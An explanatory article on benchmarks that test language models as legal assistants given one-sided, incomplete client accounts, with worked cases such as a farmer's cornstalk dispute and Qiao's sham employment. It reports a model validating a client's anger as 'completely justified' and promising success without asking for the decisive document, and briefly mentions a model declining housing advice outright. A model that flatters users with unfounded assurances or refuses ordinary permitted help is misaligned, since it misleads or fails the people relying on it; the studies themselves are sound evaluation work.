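# Benchmarking language models as legal assistants: one-sided client accounts, hidden facts and gap-finding questions

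## Why a legal benchmark would leave facts out

A legal benchmark is a fixed set of legal tasks with a method of scoring the answers. Researchers use it to measure and compare language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). In most legal benchmarks, each task contains every fact the model needs. Since 2025, however, several research groups have published benchmarks that give the model only the one-sided account a client might give a lawyer at a first meeting, with important facts missing and sometimes others wrong. To do well, a model has to notice what is missing, ask for it, and test the client's account against the evidence before reaching a legal conclusion.

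*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark based on Chinese civil judgments, gives an example of such a story. A farmer writes that Chen's sheep ate the farmer's crops, and that the farmer took one of them in retaliation. The police mediated, and the two signed a document that the farmer thought had settled the matter. Days later Chen took 500 bundles of cornstalks from the farmer's field and refused to return them, saying they were hers. The farmer had meant to sell them at 9 yuan a bundle and asks whether a suit for 4,500 yuan would succeed. Nobody can say without knowing whether the document gave Chen the cornstalks. If it did, she took only what belonged to her, but otherwise the farmer may well have a claim.

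The farmer's message is a client account, which is what the client tells the lawyer or the model, in the client's own words and from the client's side. The terms of the document are a material fact, meaning one that can change the legal outcome or the advice. They are also a hidden fact, because the benchmark's authors know them and the client account leaves them out. A legal question is an underspecified query if it lacks at least one material fact needed for a definite answer. "What did the paper you signed say?" is a gap-finding question because it asks for a missing material fact. Gap-finding questions can also ask for missing evidence or for an explanation of two inconsistent statements.

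### The client's story and the lawyer's duty to check it

In a first interview, a lawyer usually lets the client tell the story, works out which legal rules might apply, and then asks about the facts those rules depend on. The farmer's lawyer would want to see the document and find out whether the police kept a copy. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, describes the competent lawyer as someone who tests the client's narrative with follow-up questions and distinguishes between what the client feels, what the client can prove, and what the law accepts as a ground for a claim. The farmer's anger at Chen is a feeling, the removal of the cornstalks may be provable if anyone saw it happen, and whether the farmer has a legal ground for a claim depends on the document.

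Clients often leave facts out because they do not know which ones are legally relevant. A farmer who believes that a document settled one dispute, for example, has no reason to think its wording decides the next. In their survey, *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe that members of the public who turn to legal AI tools often describe their situation vaguely or incompletely, and often lack the expertise to check the advice they get. This lack of expertise makes omissions more dangerous, because users may not notice when a missing fact has made the advice wrong.

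Clients also want to win, so they may play down or conceal facts that hurt their case, and even an honest client has seen the events from only one position. *LexPilot* gives another example, in which a client is certain without proof. A labourer claims 4,380 yuan in unpaid wages from a boss called Shi, who says that a foreman, Wang, did the hiring. The labourer finds it obvious that Shi was the employer, but then mentions having signed "some sort of agreement" whose details are forgotten. A lawyer who simply accepted the labourer's view might sue the wrong man.

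For these reasons the law does not let a lawyer rely on the client's word alone. In United States federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law before anyone signs and files a claim. States have their own versions. Under Tennessee Courts' *Rule 11.02*, anyone who presents a paper to the court certifies it to the best of a belief "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The standard is objective, so sincerity is not enough. In 1991 the majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Business Guides v. Chromatic Comm. Enterprises* applied the objective standard, under an earlier wording of the federal rule, even to represented clients who sign court papers. The Tennessee rule also names unrepresented parties, so someone who goes to court with a chatbot's help and no lawyer has the duty personally, regardless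 of what the chatbot asked.

Professional ethics rules also require lawyers to look into the facts, even before a court is involved. States base these rules on model rules published by the American Bar Association. A commentary on JD Supra explains that the model rule on competence includes inquiry into the facts of the client's matter, which depends in part on getting information from the client. Since 2023, another model rule has required lawyers to "inquire into and assess" the facts of each representation, as quoted by the Colorado Judicial Branch. But a D.C. Bar report (2026) describes that rule's purpose as keeping lawyers from furthering a client's crime or fraud, so it offers little help when an honest client has forgotten what a document said.

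### What a benchmark with complete facts measures

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 tasks from 36 sources, many of them created by legal professionals. The tasks cover six types of reasoning. Four follow the sequence American lawyers use to describe legal analysis: spot the issue, recall the rule, apply the rule to the facts, and state the conclusion. The other two are interpreting legal texts and understanding legal arguments. Interpretation accounts for 119 tasks, many of them about contract clauses. The model chooses between two answers in 112 tasks and writes a free-form answer in only seven.

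One task shows how little the questions leave open. Its prompt includes the rule that one body of law governs sales of goods and another governs contracts for land and services. The model must then identify which law applies to Alice's sale of her bike to Bob for $50. A bike is a good, and no other fact about Alice or Bob could change the answer. Guha and colleagues deliberately limited the collection to questions with objectively correct answers, and they say it is of no help for evaluating reasoning on which reasonable people may differ.

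*LegalBench* includes real client accounts, but the model only has to label them. In one task, it reads a public legal aid forum post by someone who receives support from social services and does not understand why they have just been asked for a year's bank information. A lawyer would want to know which benefit this is, what the request says and whether it sets a deadline. The task is to say whether the post discusses public benefits, and the correct answer is "Yes". Guha and colleagues score such tasks by exact match with the expected label, so a model that replied with a sensible question about the request would get no credit.

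Models now do very well on this material. On Vals AI's *LegalBench* table of 1 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 86.02%, so recent models' scores hardly differ.

These scores are somewhat relevant to interviewing. A lawyer asks about the farmer's document because the lawyer knows that a settlement can transfer property, and a model that could not apply a rule to stated facts could not work out which unstated facts to look for. But in each of these tasks, somebody has already done the interviewer's work by deciding which facts were relevant, establishing that they were true and making sure there were enough of them for one answer to be right. An 88.56% score doesn't show what the model would do if nobody had done that work.

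*LegalBench* is one of many benchmarks that do this. *InsufficiencyBench*, a 2026 benchmark of incomplete legal questions, reports that existing benchmarks assume queries are fully specified. *DLawBench* reports that most legal benchmarks do not measure the interactive skills a consultation needs.

### Two pilot studies of missing facts

Benchmarks with complete facts might be good enough if people usually mentioned everything that mattered, or if models usually detected when something important was missing. Zhang and colleagues ran two pilot studies on these points before building their own benchmark.

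For the first, the researchers picked 50 Chinese civil judgments covering 10 types of claim. In each judgment, the court had named exactly two points of dispute, and two experts with master's degrees in law marked the detail that each point depended on. Sixteen undergraduates, eight law students and eight without legal training, then each wrote about all 50 cases. For each case, the student read the plaintiff's claims and the facts for two minutes. The researchers then took the text away, and the student wrote to a legal assistant from memory, as the plaintiff, asking whether the claims would succeed. The experts searched the resulting 800 consultations for the key details, allowing small errors in names and amounts.

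Students without legal training included 68.1% of the key details, compared with 86.6% for law students. Length explains little of the difference, since the two groups' texts averaged 157.6 and 174.2 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The gap looks wider when counted by consultation. Of the untrained students' 400 consultations, 176 (44%) lacked at least one of the two key details, including 79 that lacked both. Of the law students' 400, 83 (about 21%) lacked at least one.

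The sample is small, because eight undergraduates writing 50 accounts each reveal much less about people in general than 400 separate writers would. They were also retelling a stranger's case after reading it for two minutes, so some omissions must come from forgetting rather than from a failure to see what mattered, and law students may be better at remembering legal material. Real clients lived through their disputes and had longer to absorb them, but they do not start with a court's orderly statement of the facts, as these students did, and they may have reasons to keep quiet about awkward ones. It is hard to say whether the figure for real clients would be higher or lower, so 68.1% is not an estimate of what they disclose. The study does show that a fluent account of normal length can lack the fact that decides the case, and that legal training reduces the problem without removing it.

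In the second pilot, Zhang and colleagues gave the incomplete consultations to three models. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, sorted the replies into four kinds. Researchers call a language model that grades another model's answers an LLM judge. Hu and colleagues note that human assessors would otherwise do this grading.

| Kind of reply | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5 | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the information is inadequate | 7.3% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
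| General advice that works through the possibilities for the missing facts | 31.7% | 34.7% | 27.4% |
| General advice that ignores the missing facts | 19.7% | 25.1% | 32.0% |
| Direct prediction of the outcome | 41.3% | 34.4% | 36.3% |

Kimi-K2.5's reply to the farmer falls in the last row. It called the farmer's anger "completely justified", said the farmer could "absolutely" sue for the 4,500 yuan, and explained how to file the case at the local court. The excerpt that Zhang and colleagues print contains no question about the document.

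Only 4.2% to 7.3% of the models' replies told users outright that details were missing. Zhang and colleagues stress this figure, but it is a little harsh because it leaves out the replies in the second row. A reply that explains that the farmer wins if the document says one thing and loses if it says another has found the gap and told the client about it in a usable form. Counting the first two rows together, the models took account of the missing facts in roughly 32% to 41% of their replies, which is still a minority. Another reason for caution is that the human checks on DeepSeek-R1's grading cover the benchmark's main tasks but not this sorting.

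GPT-5.4 scores 86.04% on *LegalBench* in Vals AI's table, but in the pilot it ignored the missing facts in 61% of its replies, even on the generous count. The two tests differ in language and legal system, and Vals AI ran the model at its highest reasoning setting, so the results can't be compared exactly. Still, the gap makes it hard to treat a *LegalBench* score as a guide to how a model handles missing facts. *LexPilot*'s main experiment tests whether newer models do better when their instructions tell them to ask.

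### What the benchmarks give the model

Leaving facts out makes a benchmark harder to build. The people building it have to know the hidden fact, so several benchmarks start from a court judgment or a complete question and remove information. A benchmark also needs some cases with nothing missing. Otherwise, a model could score well by always asking for more information, even when it already has enough, a fault known as over-asking.

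Scoring is harder too, because a good question can take many forms and a program can't check it against a single label. Benchmarks therefore often have an LLM judge apply a rubric, a list of expert-written items that an answer either meets or fails. Hu and colleagues point out that rubrics are difficult to extend to large datasets because they require expert labour. Finally, somebody has to answer the model's questions. Some benchmarks use a simulated client, a language model instructed to play the client and answer from a fixed set of facts. The simulated client in *LexPilot* must hold back unrelated details and express uncertainty when its facts do not contain the answer.

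The main benchmarks of this kind differ in what they put in front of the model:

- *PLawBench*: Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PLawBench*, supply one-sided facts from a client and ask the model to write the questions it would put to that client.
- *DLawBench*: the model holds a consultation over several turns. Behind each case, which comes from a real court opinion, stand two versions of the facts, the client's belief and the court's record.
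- *LexPilot*: the model reads a consultation based on one of 432 Chinese civil judgments. Each judgment yields a complete consultation and one that lacks the decisive details, and a simulated client can answer questions.
- *InsufficiencyBench*: the model receives a single legal question under US law. There are 58 base questions and 144 variants with material information missing.
- SG-LegalClarify: the model receives one of 1,860 scenarios across ten areas of Singapore law. Sehwag (2026), in *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*, announced it for the company Scale AI and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority.
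- LeCoDe: the model works with dialogues from legal consultations, which Yuan and colleagues published as a dataset in 2025.

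## How a one-sided client account is written

The farmer who lost the cornstalks left out only the wording of a document, and probably did not know that it mattered. Benchmark writers can also have the client hide a fact, use the wrong word for what happened, or make two statements that cannot both be true. *PLawBench* and *DLawBench* build their accounts in very different ways, so they test somewhat different skills.

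### Four defects in a client account

A client can leave out a fact without realising it. Suppose someone asks what share of their late mother's flat they will inherit and does not mention a brother who emigrated twenty years ago. The brother may also be an heir, which would affect the share, but the client has long stopped thinking of him as part of the family. A good lawyer would ask how many children the mother had. The students in Zhang and colleagues' first pilot study showed that people can leave out such facts without a motive.

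A client can also conceal an unfavourable fact. For example, a husband says that his wife ran up a debt behind his back and asks whether he has to repay it, without mentioning that he signed the loan agreement. His account reads the same as if he had left the fact out unknowingly. When the lawyer asks about it, a client who forgot will normally answer, but one with a reason to keep quiet may dodge the question, so it is safer to ask to see the loan agreement than to ask whether he signed it.

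Sometimes the client mentions the fact but misdescribes it. Shi and colleagues give the example of clients who say someone "defrauded" them when the events do not meet the definition of fraud in criminal law. A builder who took a deposit and then did poor work may only have broken a contract. In another of their examples, people who lost money in a scheme believe they were victims of fraud, but the offence that applies is illegal fundraising. The lawyer has to find out what happened by asking what the other person promised and where the money went.

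Finally, the client's statements can conflict. For example, a client might say that she lent a friend 50,000 yuan in cash in March, then later say that she transferred the money in May. Either one statement is wrong or there were two payments, and the only way to find out is to ask. A careful reader can often spot a conflict without legal knowledge, which is not true of the other defects. A conflict can also be the only visible sign that the client is hiding something, since it is hard to leave a fact out of a long story and keep the dates consistent.

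### Three meanings of "adversarial"

The word "adversarial" could describe a client account in three senses, and a good result in one of them says little about the others.

A one-sided account can be strategically framed, meaning that the client chooses and arranges the facts so that the lawyer will take their side. A client can do this while being polite. Shi and colleagues refer to this kind of framing when they write that real users often omit or obscure key facts.

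"Adversarial" can also mean that the client challenges the lawyer. *DLawBench* has a simulated client that speaks in one of four styles. In the Adversarial style, the client has a temper, wants to win the case and resents being questioned. The facts are identical across the four styles, so an Adversarial client is ruder than a Cooperative one but no less truthful. Coping well with the rudeness therefore doesn't show that a model can detect a misleading story.

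In ordinary legal usage, the other side is the opposing party, such as the employer or the other heir, who has their own version of events. Neither benchmark lets that party speak during the consultation. The model gets information about them only from the client and has to infer what they would say.

### PLawBench: traps in the client's story

*PLawBench* has 850 questions on Chinese law. Of these, 750 ask for a case analysis, 40 ask for a legal document, and 60 belong to the question-writing task, called public legal consultation.

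The benchmark draws on published judgments, records of individual consultations and complex cases from leading Chinese law firms. For the consultation task, legal experts rewrote real judgments as speeches by the client, averaging 1,171 Chinese characters. They added traps, including contradictions that are easy to miss, misleading subplots and important evidence that the client withholds for tactical reasons. On the page where they release part of the data, Shi and colleagues say that they kept the core logic of the real cases but deliberately amplified the vague, missing and misleading elements. This is a sensible way to make a hard test, but it means the accounts can't be used to estimate how often real clients mislead their lawyers.

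The experts were 39 practising lawyers and doctoral candidates, all of whom had passed China's national legal qualification examination. For each case, one expert drafted the story and the reference answer, a second reviewed the draft without knowing who wrote it, and senior experts settled any disagreement. Each item took about three hours on average. Professors from two Chinese universities then audited a random 20% of the finished dataset. Shi and colleagues have released only 18 of the 60 consultation questions, along with the rubrics for those 18.

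#### What earns a point

Each item in a consultation rubric is a question the lawyer should ask. Shi and colleagues include a question only if it targets a single, specific fact that no other question would elicit, the client account does not already contain that fact, and the fact is pivotal to the legal relationship or to who is liable for what.

Each item is worth one to three points. A question about a decisive fact earns three, such as whether the IOU or contract for 50,000 yuan borrowed from Liu Ming in 2018 bears Li Fang's own signature. A question earns two if the fact substantially affects liability, compensation or the burden of proof, such as how many children the parents had. Details that affect the client's rights but not the main course of the case earn one, such as what role a man's wife has played in his company. These one-point details do not quite fit the condition that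 every fact be pivotal.

A model that keeps asking whether the client is hiding something, without naming a particular gap or contradiction, loses three points each time, up to six. This is a good rule because a general accusation gives an evasive client nothing specific to answer. A model that coaches the client to forge evidence loses all its points for the case.

#### Qiao's job

One printed account comes from a woman called Qiao. She says that in November 2017 her childhood friend Lin Tao, who held 30% of the shares in a trading company, got her a job there as assistant to the general manager. The manager talked to her for nearly an hour on her first day and agreed a salary of 16,000 yuan a month, with a written contract to follow the next week. She worked long hours, but the company never paid her, though it paid her social insurance until June 2018. She has checked the official records,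 which name the company as the insured unit. "Doesn't this prove that I was their employee?" she asks. She told the manager about her pregnancy in early 2018, went on maternity leave at the end of April, gave birth in May and has received no maternity pay.

In fact Qiao's employment was a pretence. Shi and colleagues print the account with bracketed notes explaining what she is hiding or distorting. They do not print the rubric for this case beside it, but it is easy to see from the notes what a lawyer would need to ask.

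| What Qiao says | What the notes reveal | A question that would bring it out |
|---|---|---|
| Lin Tao is a friend she grew up with | They were a couple | What is your relationship with Lin Tao, and what was it in 2017? |
| The manager hired her as his assistant | The job did not exist, and Lin and the manager had agreed on the story | Is there a job offer, an attendance record or a staff account in your name? |
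| She looked after three of the company's foreign customers, who sent her emails of thanks | The customers belonged to another business that Lin controlled | Which company signed the contracts with these customers and invoiced them? |
| The company paid her social insurance | She gave Lin the cash, and he paid it in the company's name | Whose money paid the contributions, and how did it reach the company? |
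| She found out in early 2018 that she was pregnant | She was already pregnant when she joined, and wanted maternity benefits | When did a doctor confirm the pregnancy, and what was the due date? |

The insurance records are the subtlest of these traps because everything in them is true. They show the company's name, and Qiao can prove it, but they do not show who bore the cost, so a model is wrong to accept them as proof of employment.

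The pregnancy is a concealed fact that a lawyer could infer from the dates. Qiao gave birth in May 2018, so unless the baby came very early, she was about three months pregnant when she joined the company in November 2017 and about five months pregnant when she says she found out. A woman can find out that late, but a lawyer should ask about it. Her account also misdescribes the three customers, who existed and did write to her but were not the company's customers. Shi and colleagues remark that the relationship with Lin does not affect how the case should come out and only makes the pretence easier to detect, so a hidden fact can be a useful clue for a lawyer without being material.

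Qiao's case is also written as a bar examination question. The question identifies Lin as her boyfriend in the first sentence, then states that the customers were really his, that the company kept no attendance record for her and gave her no staff badge, and that she paid the insurance costs herself. A candidate only has to apply employment law to these facts and decide whether Qiao can recover the 290,000 yuan she claims, whereas the model in the consultation task first has to find out most of them.

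The prompt helps the model by stating that the client's facts are one-sided and instructing it to look for concealment and bias. It also suggests questions about the other side of the story, such as whether a physical fight was mutual and who started it, or whether both spouses signed a loan. The printed prompt requires at least 25 questions, although the version that Shi and colleagues released requires 10 to 25. Good performance therefore shows that a model can find gaps when told that they exist. That is a useful skill, but the models in Zhang and colleagues' second pilot study were given no such warning.

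The task also has no client who can reply. Shi and colleagues say that effective consultation relies on iterative questioning, but their task consists of a single list. A model cannot ask Qiao about the insurance money, notice that she hesitates, and press her. Because nobody answers, the score is the same whether she forgot a fact or hid it.

### What the models asked, and what they missed

Shi and colleagues tested 24 models and reported the results in January 2026. Their paper appeared that July in the proceedings of ACL, a large conference on computational linguistics. Each model's score is the share of the available rubric points that an LLM judge awarded it.

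| Model | Consultation | Case analysis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.57% | 66.37% |
| GPT-5 | 78.71% | 62.92% |
| Qwen3-Max | 75.76% | 67.17% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview | 70.17% | 64.95% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.92% | 68.00% |
| GPT-4o | 47.86% | 41.66% |
| Ernie 5.0 Thinking Preview | 27.79% | 62.89% |

GPT-5.2 came first in consultation with 79.57%, but its lead over GPT-5 is less than one percentage point, which means little in a test of 60 cases. As with *LegalBench*, a model's score on complete facts does not reliably predict how well it interviews. GPT-5 and Ernie have practically the same score for case analysis, where the facts are supplied, but are 51 points apart in consultation. Ernie's consultation score is so low that something other than legal skill may be responsible, such as a failure to produce the list in the right form. Even without Ernie, the two rankings differ a good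 deal. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best of all 24 models at case analysis and ninth at consultation.

It is harder to say whether 79.57% is good. Shi and colleagues conclude that no model performs strongly on *PLawBench* as a whole, but they give no score for human lawyers on the same questions. The average also doesn't show which points a model lost. A lawyer who does a decent interview but misses a few one-point details could score about the same as one who never asks about the signature on the IOU and so may give completely wrong advice.

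The researchers reviewed 183 low-scoring answers and found that models often failed to connect the events a client reported with their legal consequences, and so did not identify which facts needed confirming. Models also commonly asked about an event without asking what could prove it, or asked for evidence in general when the claim needed a particular kind. If a model asks Qiao for "proof of employment", for example, she can produce the insurance records, but asking for the bank transfers behind them might expose the arrangement.

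Some faults were typical of particular models. GPT-5.2 ranked first but tended to focus on side issues instead of the key facts. Gemini 3.0 had trouble with complicated evidence and asked questions with too little legal basis. Shi and colleagues record only whether each type of error occurred in a model's answers, not how often, so their data don't show which fault lowers scores the most.

### DLawBench: what the client believes and what the court found

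A consultation in *DLawBench* ends with the model writing a legal memo. The researchers used the same court opinion as the source for the client's replies and for the standard used to check the memo.

The Chinese opinions come from China Judgments Online, the public database that *PLawBench* also used, and the American ones from CourtListener, a free collection of court decisions. All the American cases are from federal courts, and the largest share is from the Supreme Court. The researchers required each Chinese case to have enough detail for at least eight separate facts and a complete structure of claims, findings and reasoning. The guidelines then required annotators to choose as the client a party whose position the court had at least partly rejected, typically the plaintiff or appellant.

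Almost every client in *DLawBench* is wrong about something, which is surely not true of everyone who consults a lawyer. A model that treated every client's account as unreliable would therefore have an advantage on the benchmark that it would not have in practice. This advantage is limited because the memo must also preserve the facts the client got right.

Next, a language model sorted each opinion into what the parties alleged, what the court accepted as fact, and how the court reasoned. Opinions often recite both sides' allegations at length before reaching any findings, so allegations are easily mistaken for findings. A team of 25 legal annotators checked every field against the original opinion and corrected any errors before writing anything in the client's voice.

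The annotators then wrote each fact twice. The client-belief view states the fact as the client understands it, in first-person, everyday language. The court-record view states what the court found or reasoned. A fact is undisputed if the court accepted the client's version or nobody contested it. It is disputed if the court record corrects, narrows or rejects the client's belief, in which case the court-record view also explains what is wrong with that belief in law or evidence. The simulated client receives only the client-belief views, and the LLM judges receive the court-record views after the conversation.

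In one such pair, from an inheritance case, the client, Zhang A, sold a flat for 910,000 yuan and believes the following: "I later gave my father RMB 710,000 and RMB 200,000 in cash." He adds that his father wrote receipts. In the court-record view, Zhang A claimed to have made these payments and submitted receipts, but his brother and his father's widow disputed both. "Disputed" in *DLawBench* does not mean "false". Zhang A may well have made both payments, but he has not proved it, so a memo that treats them as established overrates his evidence.

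A client's disputed belief can also be about the law rather than about what happened. In one American case, police officers failed to enforce a restraining order against a woman's husband, who had taken their three daughters. She believes that state law gave her a right to enforcement because it said that officers "shall" arrest someone who breaks such an order. *DLawBench* counts her belief as disputed because the Supreme Court held that this wording did not remove police discretion. But some federal judges shared her view. A lower appeals court had sided with her, and the Supreme Court decision had a dissent.

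The guidelines list five common ways in which a client's beliefs differ from the record: clients misunderstand the facts, get the law wrong, overestimate their evidence, get confused about procedure, or blame the wrong cause. All of these are forms of misdescription. Deliberate concealment plays a much smaller part than in *PLawBench*, because the simulated client is told that it believes everything it says. It mentions facts only when the lawyer raises the topic, and one of the four styles is evasive, but the client has no secret like Qiao's to protect.

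#### The size of the collection

*DLawBench* contains 461 cases, 264 under Chinese law and 197 under US law, with 5,532 pairs of facts, an average of 12 per case. The client's account conflicts with the court record on 3,800 of these pairs. In the average case, about 69% of the facts are disputed, with a slightly higher share in the Chinese cases (70%) than in the US ones (66%).

A second legal expert reviewed each case, and automatic checks looked for legal jargon in the client's speech, but some seems to have survived. In the inheritance case, Zhang A says he thinks that property acquired after his father's remarriage must first be checked for "marital community-property interests". The English is a translation and may be stiffer than the Chinese, but few people talk like that at a first meeting. The problem arises because the annotators had to work backwards to what a client might say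 from positions that a party took in court, probably with a lawyer's help. A real new client may not have a legal theory at all.

#### Making hidden facts discoverable

To keep the test fair, the guidelines also require that the lawyer be able to discover through questions that a disputed belief is mistaken. The simulated client knows only the client-belief views, so if a correction appeared only in the court record, the model could not uncover it and would lose points however good its questions were.

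Annotators tie each mistaken belief to something the client can report without understanding its importance, such as a date, an amount, a document or a procedural step. These details often appear among the undisputed facts next to the disputed one. The second reviewer checks that a lawyer could identify or reasonably infer the error from the undisputed facts.

The rule leaves out some cases that real lawyers meet, in which a client hides a fact, no document or date hints at it, and the lawyer first hears of it from the other side. *DLawBench* excludes such cases by design. *PLawBench* can include them, but only because it gives credit for asking the right question and never has to supply the client's honest answer.

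### A settlement signed on leaving hospital

In the work-injury case in *DLawBench*, for example, the client, Huang, opens by describing how he or she signed a compensation agreement with the factory after an injury at work, and later learned that the payment may have been far below the benefits due.

Huang has a theory about this. The factory applied pressure, so the agreement must be invalid or illegal, and the factory should now simply pay the difference between the settlement and the full benefits. A lawyer who accepted this would ask about the pressure and start drafting a claim. The court record suggests a different approach:

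- **17 July 2009:** Huang suffers the injury.
- **3 August 2009:** The factory applies for work-injury recognition, the official decision that an injury is work-related.
- **4 August 2009:** Huang leaves hospital and on the same day signs a one-time settlement for 4,000 yuan. The agreement also purports to give up recognition and any assessment of disability. With the medical and related expenses that the factory had already advanced, Huang has received 6,927.92 yuan in total.
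- **9 February 2010:** An official assessment finds a grade-ten disability. This is the mildest of China's ten grades, but the statutory benefits for it are still much higher than what the factory paid.

The first court to hear the case considered the agreement voluntary. The appeal court revoked it because it was grossly unfair, but rejected Huang's view that it was invalid for breaking a mandatory rule of law.

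An invalid contract never had any effect, whereas a revocable one stands unless the disadvantaged party asks a court in time to set it aside and the court agrees. Coercion is hard to establish on this record. Gross unfairness has much better support, because Huang signed on the day of discharge, before anyone had assessed the disability, for a sum far below the statutory benefits, and without knowing that the factory had applied the day before for the official recognition that could lead to benefits. This last fact is especially damaging to the factory, because it had Huang sign away a process it had just started itself.

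The rubric lists the questions the lawyer has to ask. The lawyer has to find out what the agreement says, whether it waives anything, and when Huang signed it relative to leaving hospital. The lawyer also has to find out who applied for work-injury recognition, when, and whether Huang knew about the application at the time of signing. The date and grade of the disability assessment matter because they show what Huang could not have known in August. The lawyer also has to ask about every payment and receipt, since the money already received will count against any later award.

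Two further questions don't concern the fairness of the settlement. The first is whether the one-year period for revoking the agreement has expired. If it has, the best argument in the case may be useless, and nothing in Huang's opening would alert the lawyer to this. The second is whether Huang has gone to labour arbitration or begun a separate claim for the benefits. Huang did try arbitration and has a notice refusing the case.

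Questioning the client can uncover all of these facts. Huang's beliefs include not having known that the recognition process was under way, so asking who applied, and when, would reveal the sequence of events on 3 and 4 August. How easily it emerges depends on the simulated client's style. A cooperative Huang answers targeted questions with the dates and documents, while a withdrawn one gives answers like "I signed on the day I left the hospital" and may need a separate question about each document.

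The correct advice, partly unwelcome to Huang, is to seek revocation for gross unfairness and drop the argument that the agreement is invalid. Winning would not get Huang the money, because the revocation case does not decide the amount of the benefits, and Huang would have to recover those separately, with the 6,927.92 yuan deducted. Huang was right that the factory had paid far too little, but wrong about why the agreement was defective and what would follow from setting it aside.

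The memo from Olmo-3-32B-Think, one of the weaker models in the test, shows what happens when a model doesn't use the anchors. It discussed whether the agreement was invalid, gave the compensation as 40,000 yuan instead of 4,000, and treated whether the factory had failed to report the injury as a key issue. The factory had reported the injury on 3 August, and Huang's best argument depended on that fact.

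## Which missing facts matter

Huang's first account of the settlement with the factory leaves out the date of the disability assessment and the weather on the day of the injury. Only the date matters, and a benchmark needs a rule that explains why. Otherwise its designers could count any omitted detail as a missing fact.

A missing fact is material if it has at least two plausible values that lead to different legal outcomes or different advice. A lawyer can test this by assuming one value, working out the advice, then doing the same with another value and comparing the results.

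Suppose someone in Tennessee asks whether it is too late to sue a shop whose guard locked them in a storeroom, but doesn't say when this happened. Tennessee allows one year to bring a claim of false imprisonment, according to Best Lawyers. The date is therefore material, because the client still has time to sue if it happened last month but is almost certainly too late if it happened three years ago. The advice would be the same whatever the client had gone to the shop to buy.

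*When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to medicine, where a simple score can settle whether any material fact is missing. One such score estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two for a previous stroke. Two or more points mean high risk. An 80-year-old with heart failure already has two points, so the doctor needs no more facts. Another patient has high blood pressure but neither heart failure nor diabetes, and the doctor doesn't know the patient's age or whether there has been a stroke. The doctor knows three of the five facts about this patient, compared with two about the first, but can't classify the risk because the score could be anything from one to four.

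Watanabe and colleagues found that language models tend to confuse the amount of relevant information with its sufficiency. They showed models two cases and asked which contained enough information, then added a relevant fact to the insufficient case that still left it insufficient. Claude Opus 4.5's error rate rose from 12.5% to 23.3%, even at the highest reasoning setting tested. GPT-5.5's rose from 1.7% to 5.0%, too small a change to rule out chance. These were short, artificial medical cases, so the effect may differ in law. If it carries over, a model could judge an account with as much relevant detail as Qiao's to be complete when the deciding fact is missing.

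### Hard cases for the test

Some facts change only the amount of money. If cornstalks sell for 8 yuan a bundle instead of 9, the farmer should claim 4,000 yuan instead of 4,500. That makes the price material under the test, but a lawyer can tell without it whether the farmer has a good claim. A yes-or-no test misses this difference in importance, but *PLawBench* reflects it by giving some questions three points and others one.

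An amount can also determine whether a claim is worth pursuing, whether a settlement is unfair, or which court can hear a case. If the cornstalks were worth 200 yuan altogether, a lawsuit might cost more than it could recover. In Huang's case, the unfairness of the settlement depended on how little the factory had paid. In the United States, a federal court can generally hear a state-law dispute between citizens of different states only if more than $75,000 is at stake.

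Other facts matter only if something else is true. The price of the cornstalks, for example, is irrelevant if the document gave them to Chen. The price still passes the test if the test considers every plausible combination of the other missing facts. But a sensible lawyer asks about the document first, because the answer may make the question about price unnecessary. A score that counts only the missing facts a model mentions gives no credit for asking in the right order.

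The client may also leave out a fact that the claim requires. Title VII, the main US federal law against discrimination at work, covers only employers with at least 15 employees. A client who describes months of harassment in detail but never mentions how many people the firm employs has left out a material fact. *Jurisdictionality and the States* (2022) recounts that in *Arbaugh v. Y&H*, the employer objected that it had fewer than 15 employees after a jury had already found for the worker.

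Whether such an objection defeats the claim can depend on its timing. US courts treat some requirements as jurisdictional, meaning that a court has no power to decide the case unless they are met. *The Jurisdictional Label* explains that the parties cannot waive these requirements and can raise a defect at any stage, even for the first time on appeal. The Supreme Court held in 2006 that the 15-employee rule was not jurisdictional, so Arbaugh's employer had objected too late. FindLaw describes another case, in which an appeals court dismissed a company's claim because the company had missed a six-year deadline, although the government had not raised the deadline on appeal. Both the employer's size and the deadline are material at a first interview, since no lawyer should rely on the other side to overlook them.

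The hardest part of the test is deciding what counts as "plausible". The farmer could be twelve years old and unable to sue alone, but nothing suggests it, so no lawyer would ask. How unlikely a possibility must be before a lawyer can ignore it depends on how long it takes to ask and how much harm would follow if it is true. Asking about a deadline takes seconds, and missing one can end the case, so the question is worth asking even when the client is probably in time.

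Two lawyers could therefore apply the test carefully and disagree. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) reports a similar problem with general questions about written passages. Its method of judging whether a passage contained enough information did well on open-ended questions, but on two other datasets it did much worse than simply asking a model. The paper attributes this to the subjective definition of "sufficient".

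### InsufficiencyBench: switches, gates and fatal prerequisites

Samuel Vincent and four colleagues published *InsufficiencyBench* in August 2026. Practising attorneys annotated its 202 queries, which span six areas of law and 24 US jurisdictions. *InsufficiencyBench* sorts the missing elements into eight categories and distinguishes three structures that lawyers would recognise from ordinary cases: switch, gating and fatal prerequisite.

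A switch is a fact that determines which rule applies. In US defamation law, for example, a public figure has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. A private person usually has to show only that the speaker was careless, so the same false statement could give a shopkeeper a good claim and a senator a poor one. The state where the events took place is often a switch. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) uses the example of a tenant who writes that the landlord will not repair the heat, without naming the state. A model that says it cannot give legal advice about housing law gets credit for caution but fails one of the paper's tests. This seems right, because the model could have asked where the tenant lives.

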